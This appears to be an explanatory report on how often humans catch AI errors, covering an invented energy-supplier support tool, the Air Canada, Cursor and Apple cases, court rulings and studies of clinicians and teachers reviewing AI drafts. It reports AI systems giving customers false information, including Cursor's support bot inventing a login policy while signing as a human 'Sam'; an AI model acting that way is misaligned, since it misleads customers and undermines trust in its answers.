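Glassman and colleagues propose an alternative to summaries that keeps the whole text on the screen. A language model repeatedly removes less important words, and the interface shows those words in progressively lighter grey. The darkest words form a short version, and the rest remain legible. The researchers report that people who used it answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately than people who read ordinary text. An earlier version let readers hide the faint words, but the researchers concluded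 that this removed the benefit, because readers can't judge whether a word should have been removed if they can't see it.

With this design, the sentence about the dialysis machine would still be in front of the clerk, perhaps in pale grey, but a clerk with a long queue might skip it. Glassman and colleagues concede that people can miss things they are in a position to notice, and Glassman and Kummerfeld add that the extra context can create so much friction that people stop using the system. Similarly, the four conditions establish who could catch an error but not how often those people do, and even professional reviewers miss some errors.

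### First checkers for the chatbot, emails and summaries

The table applies the trace to the first three touchpoints of the support tool. All the details are invented. Touchpoint D, the automatic refund, needs separate treatment because the system issues it without human approval.

| Touchpoint | Error | First checker | Nominal checkers and what they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chatbot answer | Says there is no exit fee when it is £45 | The customer, who can look in the contract | None before the switch |
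| B. Email draft | Uses the wrong customer name | The agent | None |
| B. Email draft | Says the £45 charge was a mistake | An agent who knows the tariff | A new agent, who lacks the time to look it up |
| B. Email draft | Gives the £45 fee but omits the waiver | The customer, who can look in the contract | The agent, who lacks the knowledge or the time |
| C. Case summary | Says no fee was due | The billing clerk, who can open the tariff records | None |
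| C. Case summary | Omits the dialysis machine | Nobody before harm | The clerk, who lacks the evidence |

The two entries for the customer are correct only if the customer still has the contract, can understand it and has time to read it before acting. Many customers will trust the supplier's answer instead, as an Air Canada passenger did when the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. A stricter auditor could reasonably enter "nobody" in both rows, and should do so if the contract is hard to find.

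The agent is the first checker for the third row only while the team has experienced staff. If a new agent sends the draft, the next person to read it is the customer, who has £45 to gain by staying silent. The supplier could lose its first checker through ordinary staff turnover, even if the software stays the same.

In the last row, the customer knows about the dialysis machine but never sees the summary. Asking clerks to read summaries more carefully wouldn't help, because the fact they need is only in the transcript.

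### The moral crumple zone

Naming a checker who can't catch the error also creates someone to blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human operator absorbs the blame. This protects the technology's reputation and can draw attention away from its designers and managers.

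One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They had the power to act, but because the evidence in front of them was wrong, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

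The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish thinks the pilots had enough information to recover, but that the system's design and their limited practice at manual flying made it hard for them to use it.

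Elish doesn't clear the operators of blame in either case, and she says the Three Mile Island staff made the accident worse. Her argument concerns public perceptions of blame, especially in the United States, and a few famous accidents can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. It doesn't always, since press reports on the Therac-25 blamed the computer. She points out that those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

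A fatal 2018 collision in Arizona is harder to judge. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver could see the road and had a brake pedal, so she seems to meet the four conditions. But Htin argues that attention fades when people passively monitor a system that rarely fails. Sterz and colleagues would count this as a lack of self-control if the job was so dull that a normal person couldn't help drifting off. An auditor should therefore ask whether someone has time for each check and could stay attentive through a whole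 shift.

The energy supplier would create a moral crumple zone if it held agents responsible for every email but gave them 90 seconds for checks that take three minutes. Agents would be blamed for errors they didn't have time to catch, because each reply would carry their name and not that of the manager who set the quota.

### Why someone still has to be accountable

Companies still have reasons to name responsible people. Elish considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must justify their decisions to pay more attention, but they warn that a reviewer who has to file a report after overriding the system may let a doubtful output through to avoid writing the report.

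Their account also helps to decide whom to hold responsible. A person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and more than one person can meet these conditions. For the exit fee, the new agent with 90 seconds doesn't meet them, but the head of support does, because they know how long the check takes and can change the quota. An audit can therefore record a separate owner for each error path, who has to make sure that the first checker can do the job. Htin proposes moving negligence law in this direction, so that an organisation would be negligent if it put a human in charge of an AI system without designing the work around human abilities. It would also have to train staff on the system's failures.

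Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, would also move people to a different point in the process. Like Htin, they doubt that people can stay alert while watching a reliable system for errors. They propose "non-delegable junctures", steps whose standards of quality come from human judgement, so that an AI could not take them over without defeating their purpose. Because the argument is based on that purpose, it would hold however capable the AI became.

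One example is qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort texts such as interviews into categories. An AI may suggest categories and apply the finished set, but people must choose the concepts that matter in the field, accept or reject each category, and discuss the result with colleagues or the people studied. The software prevents the AI that applies the categories from starting until a person has documented the discussion, and from changing the categories as it works.

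At the energy supplier, the tariff manager could take on such a step by approving each version of the official list of fees and waivers before it goes live. The chatbot could quote the list but not change it. She would do this work before any customer asked a question, with the contracts open beside her, so she would be better placed to catch an error than an agent with a queue of customers waiting. The chatbot could still quote the wrong line, so the supplier would also need a first checker for the chatbot's answers.

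Lehle and Kaesmayr present no evidence that the design improves anyone's work, and they say each field would have to identify its own junctures. The safeguard still depends partly on the operator's vigilance, although they describe it as part of the structure and independent of vigilance. The software can force a person to approve something, but it can't make them read it. If the tariff manager had ten minutes to approve 400 price changes, she would be a nominal checker too.

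## What happens when the customer is the first person able to catch it?

When the energy supplier's chatbot gets an exit fee wrong, only the customer reads the answer before it costs money. Air Canada, Cursor and Apple also relied on the public to catch their AI systems' errors, and learned of them from complaints.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the first case in detail. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers but did not accept claims after travel. Its chatbot wrongly stated that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. Moffatt booked a next-day flight for $794.98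 (Canadian) and later a return flight for $845.38.

In the chatbot's answer, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", which gave the correct rule. Moffatt saw the answer in time, had the evidence one click away and could have held off booking, which meets three of the four conditions for a first checker. The fourth, having the time and attention to check, is more doubtful for someone who was flying to a grandmother's funeral the next day and would have had to compare two parts of a website.

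An employee also came close to catching the error. Moffatt phoned the airline that day to ask about the discount, and the employee said each flight would cost roughly $380. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether the discount could be claimed after travel. The employee may well have known the rule, but a customer who thinks they already know it has no reason to ask.

The refund claim exposed the error. Moffatt applied on 17 November, exchanged emails with the airline for weeks, and in February sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. It would have been harder for a customer who hadn't saved the conversation to prove what the chatbot had said.

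The dispute went to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, where tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The phrase "separate legal entity" is his summary of a position that the airline never explained, although *When chatbots mislead*, a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks, presents it as the airline's own argument.

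Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He said the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The correct rule was available elsewhere on the site, but he said the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

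The company may therefore have to pay when the customer doesn't check, even if an audit lists the customer as first checker. The decision has limited reach because, as Business Law Today points out, it does not come from a court. It also leaves open whether a contract term could have protected Air Canada, because the airline tried to rely on its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but did not submit the relevant part.

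### Cursor's invented policy

Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer against a page on the same site, but customers of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, had nothing similar to check. In April 2025 the software began logging some of them out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that those who asked customer support received an email from "Sam" describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email presented "one device per subscription" as a security feature. Sam was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist.

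Customers can't easily check a rule that does not exist. Someone who searched the company's website and found nothing might reasonably have concluded that the policy was too new to appear there. The logouts matched the email's description, which also seemed to confirm the policy. The human name, Sam, removed another reason for doubt. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that the programmer who received the reply did not know Sam was not a person, and that other users took his Reddit post about it as confirmation of a real change.

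So customers lacked the evidence, and the staff who had it did not review the email before it went out. The error surfaced when customers complained in public, and by then some were already cancelling their subscriptions. A company representative corrected it on Reddit about three hours later. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes co-founder Michael Truell's statement: "We have no such policy." He blamed a "front-line AI support bot" and wrote that the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts.

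Cursor also refunded the user and began labeling AI-written support emails, according to dev.ua. A label gives customers a reason to doubt a reply, but they would still have to ask someone at the company for the correct policy. The publicity helped in this case because many people had the same problem at once and shared their experiences. If a bot invents a rule for a single customer, who accepts it and pays for a second subscription, the company may never find out.

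### Apple's news summaries

The people who received Apple's news summaries were not the ones best placed to recognise mistakes in them. In late 2024, iPhones with Apple's new AI features began condensing several notifications from one app into a short summary. In December, a summary of BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. In January, before the darts player Luke Littler had played the world championship final, another summary named him as the winner.

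Readers could have found the real story by opening the BBC's app, but they had little reason to, because the summary appeared under the BBC's name and people read notifications largely to decide whether to open anything. The BBC's editors would have recognised the mistake immediately, because they knew what they had published. However, Apple's software wrote the summaries on readers' phones, so the editors had no routine way to see them, and only Apple could correct them.

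The BBC complained to Apple in December. Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary, then in mid-January 2025 suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. When it brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 that July, it asked users to opt in and warned them that a summary might change a headline's meaning. The warning gave readers a reason to check the summaries, but they still had to find any errors themselves.

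### How often people open the source

Google also expects readers to verify AI Overviews by looking further, and defends the feature partly on the ground that they can, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The Pew Research Center's 2025 analysis of Google searches suggests that few people check AI summaries through the links provided. The analysis covered the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page contained an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

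Google disputed the findings, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. The comparison also has a weakness, because summaries tend to appear for certain kinds of question, and people might have clicked less on those pages anyway. The 1% figure does not depend on that comparison, but it measures clicks rather than checks. Some people click to read more, not to check the answer, and others know enough to judge it without clicking. Many searches also concern things that nobody needs to verify.

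These figures give the energy supplier reason to doubt any catch rate that assumes customers will follow a link. In the invented example, customers notice 10 of the chatbot's 100 wrong answers each week. That rate may be too low for customers who are about to pay a fee and have their contract in front of them, and too high for everyone else.

Opening the source doesn't always help either. In the Thoughtworks post, an employee recounts using the firm's AI tool to find its sabbatical policy, following the steps, obtaining the approvals and applying. The employee learned only afterward of a 60-day notice period, which appeared in a global leave policy but not on the page for North America. The tool had reproduced that page correctly, so comparing the answer with its source would not have revealed the notice period.

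### The defence that users were warned

Companies often respond that users know AI makes mistakes and should check for themselves. Courts have disagreed about how far this protects a company.

The German ruling that Marai and colleagues cite came from a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), in case 26 O 869/26. Two related publishers sued Google over AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for the name "Verlagshaus24" together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. It also connected the publishers with companies they had nothing to do with. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

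Google argued that the links showed readers where the information came from. At the hearing, it added that users could compare the overview with the linked pages and generally knew they had to. The judges accepted that this might be true but did not think it removed liability. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete statement by itself, the newspaper is liable for it even if the article inside would correct the impression. The judges applied the same rule to the overview because it was also complete by itself.

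The judges also objected that if everyone had to treat the overviews as unreliable and open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. Any company faces the same difficulty if it promotes an AI answer as a way to save time and then, when the answer is wrong, blames the customer for not checking it.

A reader could have caught the false connection by opening the law firm's article and seeing that it did not mention the publishers, but had little reason to do so. The publishers recognised the error immediately but could not remove it. Their lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. LG München I held that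 Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages itself and had not done so even after the complaint. Google later showed different overviews, some of which explicitly distinguished the publisher from the dubious company.

The judgment is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Foo (2026), in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, reports that Google plans to appeal and describes the case as one of "specific and narrow errors". Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition dispute. It held that users understand AI overviews as summaries of other people's websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*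 (2026).

An American court has accepted a version of the warning defence. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint about firearms, and after several failed attempts it produced a false account in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds.

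One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that when Riehl first asked for the summary, ChatGPT responded that it could not access the internet. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* adds that OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate information and that the output contained contradictions and other warning signs. Walters also failed to show that Riehl believed the claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The other grounds were that Walters could not prove OpenAI was at fault or recover damages.

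Riehl was a journalist, and his conversation contained several signs that something was wrong. Someone who searches for a publisher's name on Google or asks an airline about a fare is much less able to catch an error. The laws also differ, so the warnings alone can't explain why OpenAI won and Google lost. But the Georgia ruling gives little support to a company whose only warning is in its terms of use, because the judge relied on much more than those terms.

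AEI (2025), a think tank in Washington, argues that the Georgia decision is good policy because it encourages companies both to warn users repeatedly and to reduce errors. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn say the company was not negligent, since it leads the industry in reducing false output and takes great trouble to warn users about the rest. But a warning costs far less than a more accurate product, so if courts gave full credit for warnings, companies would have less reason to pay for accuracy.

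For each warning, an auditor only needs to record where it appears, whether the customer sees it before acting, and what the customer could then do, not predict how the next court will decide. If the energy supplier's chatbot had "AI can make mistakes" written under it, the customer would see the warning in time but wouldn't learn from it which part of the answer to doubt or where to find the exit fee.

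### The case against reviewing every answer

Vendors have a reasonable argument for leaving some errors to customers. Thoughtworks lists the benefits of AI customer service as faster replies, availability around the clock and a lower cost per request. A company that had staff approve every answer would lose most of these. If the energy supplier's agents spent three minutes on each of the chatbot's 2,000 weekly answers, the reviews would take 100 hours a week, and customers who wrote at midnight would wait until morning. (All of these figures are invented.)

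Many answers don't justify the expense. A customer given the wrong phone line hours wastes one call, while one given the wrong exit fee loses £45. Google makes a similar argument when it tells Foo that the overwhelming majority of its AI Overviews are accurate. Even if that is true, that share doesn't show how much harm the inaccurate ones do or whether anyone can correct them.

Cursor continued to automate support after its bot invented a policy. In December 2025, Truell announced that an internal AI help desk was handling 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Employees are arguably a safer audience than customers, since they can ask a colleague whether a policy exists.

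A middle course is to review only the answers that could do serious harm. Thoughtworks recommends having a person review high-stakes cases before the chatbot gives a definitive answer, and handing the conversation to staff when the system's confidence is low. Suppose that 150 of the energy supplier's 2,000 weekly answers concern fees and the chatbot gets 20% of those wrong. Reviewing them would take seven and a half hours a week, and an agent would see 30 of the week's 100 errors.

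It is hard to choose which answers to send to an agent. A confidence score won't flag a wrong answer that the system rates as certain, and a question about a bereavement fare could easily look routine. It is safer to select by topic and send an agent every answer about a fee, a deadline or a refund, whatever its confidence score. The saving then depends on how many of the 30 errors the agents notice.

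## How many errors do professional reviewers catch?

The invented figures so far are based on the energy supplier's agents noticing 70% of the errors they see, which would stop 21 of the 30 wrong answers about fees. In the closest study of real professionals, participants caught less than 35% of errors.

### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave them 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it in the simulation. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

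- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, so they caught about one in three. For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

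For each error, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent the draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 missed the error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the mistake in, as the supplier's agent did with the exit fee.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% considered its drafts safe to use. At least 14 of the 20 must therefore have called the drafts safe after sending a patient a faulty one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a similar pattern in a classification experiment, where participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also tended to find it more helpful. The 1993 experiment on complacency found the opposite relationship between attitude and detection, so a reviewer's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

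With only 20 participants, the study can't measure miss rates precisely. If 13 of 20 miss an error, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%. All the physicians worked in one region, and the patients were fictitious. In practice, doctors might catch more errors if they know the patient's history, or fewer if they are rushed. Because every participant worked from AI drafts, the study can't show how many mistakes the same physicians would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

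Even so, it is better evidence than a guess. If reviewers caught one error in three, the supplier's agents would stop 10 of the 30 wrong answers about fees. They would spend seven and a half hours a week on the reviews, or 45 minutes for each error caught. At the email desk, 67 of the 100 wrong drafts would get through each week instead of 30.

### What hospital records reveal about review

Studies of real patient messages cover far more cases, but they measure the work of reviewing rather than the errors that reviewers catch. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York City. Between October 2023 and August 2024, an AI tool drafted a reply to every patient message they received. They started from the draft 19.4% of the time, and usage rose from 12% to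 20% as the health system refined its prompts.

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that, in a sample of more than 55,000 messages, the typical reply took 331 seconds with an AI draft and 355 seconds without one. In many cases, the time staff spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts cancelled out the 24 seconds saved. The tool also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to look through.

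These logs can't be used to calculate a catch rate. A doctor who ignored a draft may have spotted an error, disliked the tone or never read it, and a doctor who used one may have sent a mistake along with it. Low usage limits the damage because errors in unused drafts don't reach patients, but we can infer little from it about how carefully people read the drafts they use.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) is a larger analysis from Dartmouth College, based on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The researchers used most of the conversations to train models. They then tested the models on three sets of 100 to 300 messages, where another language model compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written. No clinician edited an AI draft in the study. The study is easy to misread from the university's press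 release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, which cites the 146,000 conversations and warns that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies.

That comparison produces two numbers. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combine them into one score:

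edit score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, scored 0.24. A low score therefore doesn't mean a draft is wrong, because two competent clinicians can answer the same patient quite differently.

The study's more useful finding is that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2%. Dartmouth's release gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, whereas a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer would see a plausible draft and have to think of the missing question unaided.

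*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, staff seldom used the drafts, nearly always needed to edit them, and did not consistently save time. Researchers commonly measured message length and edit distance (how much the final text differs from the draft). Neither measures safety, since rewriting a greeting adds more edit distance than correcting one digit in a dose.

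### When teachers think an AI gave the mark

The physicians may have missed errors because medicine is difficult. An experiment with teachers largely rules out that explanation (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*). Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece looked at a student's exercise in their own field, along with a list that showed which of the five answers were correct and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

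The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, while others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system. Each teacher then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

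| Suggested mark | Average distance if a colleague gave it | Average distance if an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it. The gap was about 14% in the raw averages and 0.30 points, or 22%, after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences among the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

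An average distance can't show whether teachers made fewer corrections or smaller ones, so it doesn't establish the lower likelihood of correction that Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes. A teacher who accepted the harsh mark would have been three points off, so on average the teachers corrected only about half of the error, whoever they thought had made it. Some of the remaining difference may be ordinary disagreement about marking, since no group marked the same work without a suggestion.

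Megalokonomou attributes the effect to people reading strictness as competence. The evidence for this is weak, because the teachers judged the grader's ability only after entering their own mark, and in both scenarios they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the researchers urge caution in comparing these groups because some estimates overlap.

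The experiment was an online survey that took a median of about seven minutes, and no real student's mark depended on it. Each teacher marked only one exercise with a suggested grade. Real marking is less clear-cut, which could make teachers defer more or think harder for themselves.

If the same asymmetry applied at the energy supplier, an agent would be more likely to let through a draft that wrongly refused a refund than one that wrongly granted it. Nobody has tested this on customer support, but it would matter because customers would miss out on refunds they were owed.

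### Where review works better

People also make mistakes without AI, so customers can be better off with reviewed AI drafts than without them, even if the review misses many errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft, and a third gave the AI instructions for revising its draft. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

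Raters marked answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times, edited drafts 7 times and drafts revised by instruction 5 times. They also rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and more complete. The reviewers caught some serious mistakes. One draft assured patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation, and a doctor corrected it. Another told patients to fast for six hours, when two would have been enough.

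The comparison may make the AI look better than it is, because doctors who wrote from scratch produced about 90 characters per answer, against 335 for edited drafts, and a longer answer has more room to be complete. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count the draft errors that doctors missed. But they compared the quality of the answers patients would have received with and without AI drafts, which the study of the 20 physicians couldn't do.

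An audit of the supplier's email desk needs the same comparison. If agents made a mistake in 4% of the replies they wrote unaided (another invented figure), they would send 80 wrong emails a week, compared with 67 when they use AI drafts and catch one in three errors. The supplier might reasonably keep the drafts, although the AI's mistakes could be more serious than the agents' own.

Reviewers also correct facts when they know from their own experience what happened. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes that an AI had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients at 200 medical visits. The most frequent edits concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while only 7.2% concerned style. The clinicians had taken part in the conversations, so they had evidence beyond the draft, which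 may explain why they corrected its substance. The edits don't show which errors the clinicians missed.

Reviewers also differ greatly in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Changing more words doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors, but with differences this large, a team's average could hide a reviewer who approves almost everything.

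Some professionals give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists underweighted them and misjudged how much the predictions overlapped with their own information. The study doesn't report how often radiologists caught wrong predictions, but it shows that professionals don't always defer to AI. The form of the advice may be one reason. A radiologist has an image to interpret, whereas a support agent gets a finished email and can send it without forming a view of the case.

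### Why reviewers miss errors

Biro and colleagues suggest several causes, including reliance on automation, fatigue and a failure to consider other diagnoses once the AI has offered a plausible one, but they didn't test any of these. Other studies provide direct evidence for some of the causes, and the rest are inferences.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. The ophthalmologists edited only 34 of 144 drafts when they could change the text directly. One of them left in advice that patients could wash their hair a week after surgery, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". The comparison with answers written from scratch shows that drafts change what doctors send, but the claim that drafts lead them to give worse advice is based on what they said in group discussions. The teachers also stayed close to the suggested mark, but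 their experiment tested the effect of the AI label, not the effect of seeing a mark.

Confident AI output can also reduce the effort people put into checking, as it did in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Yet participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore check less without trusting the AI more, and telling that person to be sceptical of AI may not make them look anything up.

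Time pressure is a plausible reason for missed errors, though none of these studies isolated it. Drafts saved the ophthalmologists time mainly when they sent them unchanged. They took about 50 seconds to edit a draft and 52 to write an answer from scratch, which was not a statistically significant difference. The average across all drafts, edited or not, was 28 seconds, which implies roughly 21 seconds for a draft sent unchanged. That is enough time to read the question and the answer but not to look anything up.

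Almost all of the saving therefore came from drafts that the doctors didn't edit. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that the tool would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians edited less than 30% of a draft's content. If the supplier raised its agents' quotas because of such savings, it would be relying on them to leave most drafts unedited. But giving the agents more time might not be enough for them to catch errors. The teachers had only one exercise to mark, with the right and wrong answers identified, and still corrected only about half of the error on average.

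Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians relaxed because most drafts were fine, even though 4 of the 18 contained an error. Errors may be rarer in practice. In a 2024 study, reviewers judged 7% of AI-drafted replies unsafe if nobody edited them, according to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*. If rarity does lower vigilance, physicians at work would catch a smaller share of errors than those in the simulation, and the errors left in a more accurate model's drafts would be harder to catch. None of these studies varied the error rate, so this is still an inference for AI drafts.

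The evidence that omissions are harder to catch than false statements is also weak. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed each of the other errors, including the typo, and a difference of at most two physicians is too small to support a conclusion. The ophthalmologists made 39 deletions and 14 additions in the drafts they edited directly. That could mean they overlooked omissions, or that the drafts were too long.

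When one ophthalmologist wrote answers from scratch, she kept asking herself whether she was forgetting something. Her account suggests that people who review a finished draft may be less likely to ask this. The supplier's agent would need to ask it to notice a missing fee waiver.

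## How can a team measure the errors that get through its own product?

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught about one error in three, but the energy supplier's agents deal with different errors and have different evidence. The supplier needs to measure its own catch rate, which it can't calculate from its log of reviewed emails. Suppose agents corrected 240 faulty drafts last month. If the model wrote 250 faulty drafts, they caught nearly all of them, and if it wrote 800, they caught 30%. The log would be the same in both cases because it doesn't record the errors that agents missed.

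Companies that have to prove their human oversight works under the EU's AI Act face the same difficulty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two kinds of proof. A checklist can cheaply confirm that staff received training and have a stop button, but it doesn't show that they notice errors. An empirical test has staff oversee the system for a set time and records whether they detect and override wrong outputs. This test takes expertise and money, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. A support team can run a small version of it with its own emails.

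### Two ways to find the missed errors

The team can recheck a random sample of past work, or it can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the agents catch.

Suppose the email desk now handles 10,000 drafts a month, 4% of them (400) are wrong, and agents catch 60% of the wrong ones. All the figures for the supplier are invented, and the team doesn't know the two percentages yet. For a recheck, a tariff specialist picks 500 drafts at random. She works out the right reply to each customer from the tariff terms, then compares it with the AI's draft and the email the agent sent. On average, she would find 20 wrong drafts, 12 of which the agents had corrected.

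This gives the team an error rate and a catch rate from real mistakes. But 20 is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 39% to 78%. The specialist will also miss some errors, probably the ones that agents find hard too, so the recheck is likely to overstate the agents' catch rate.

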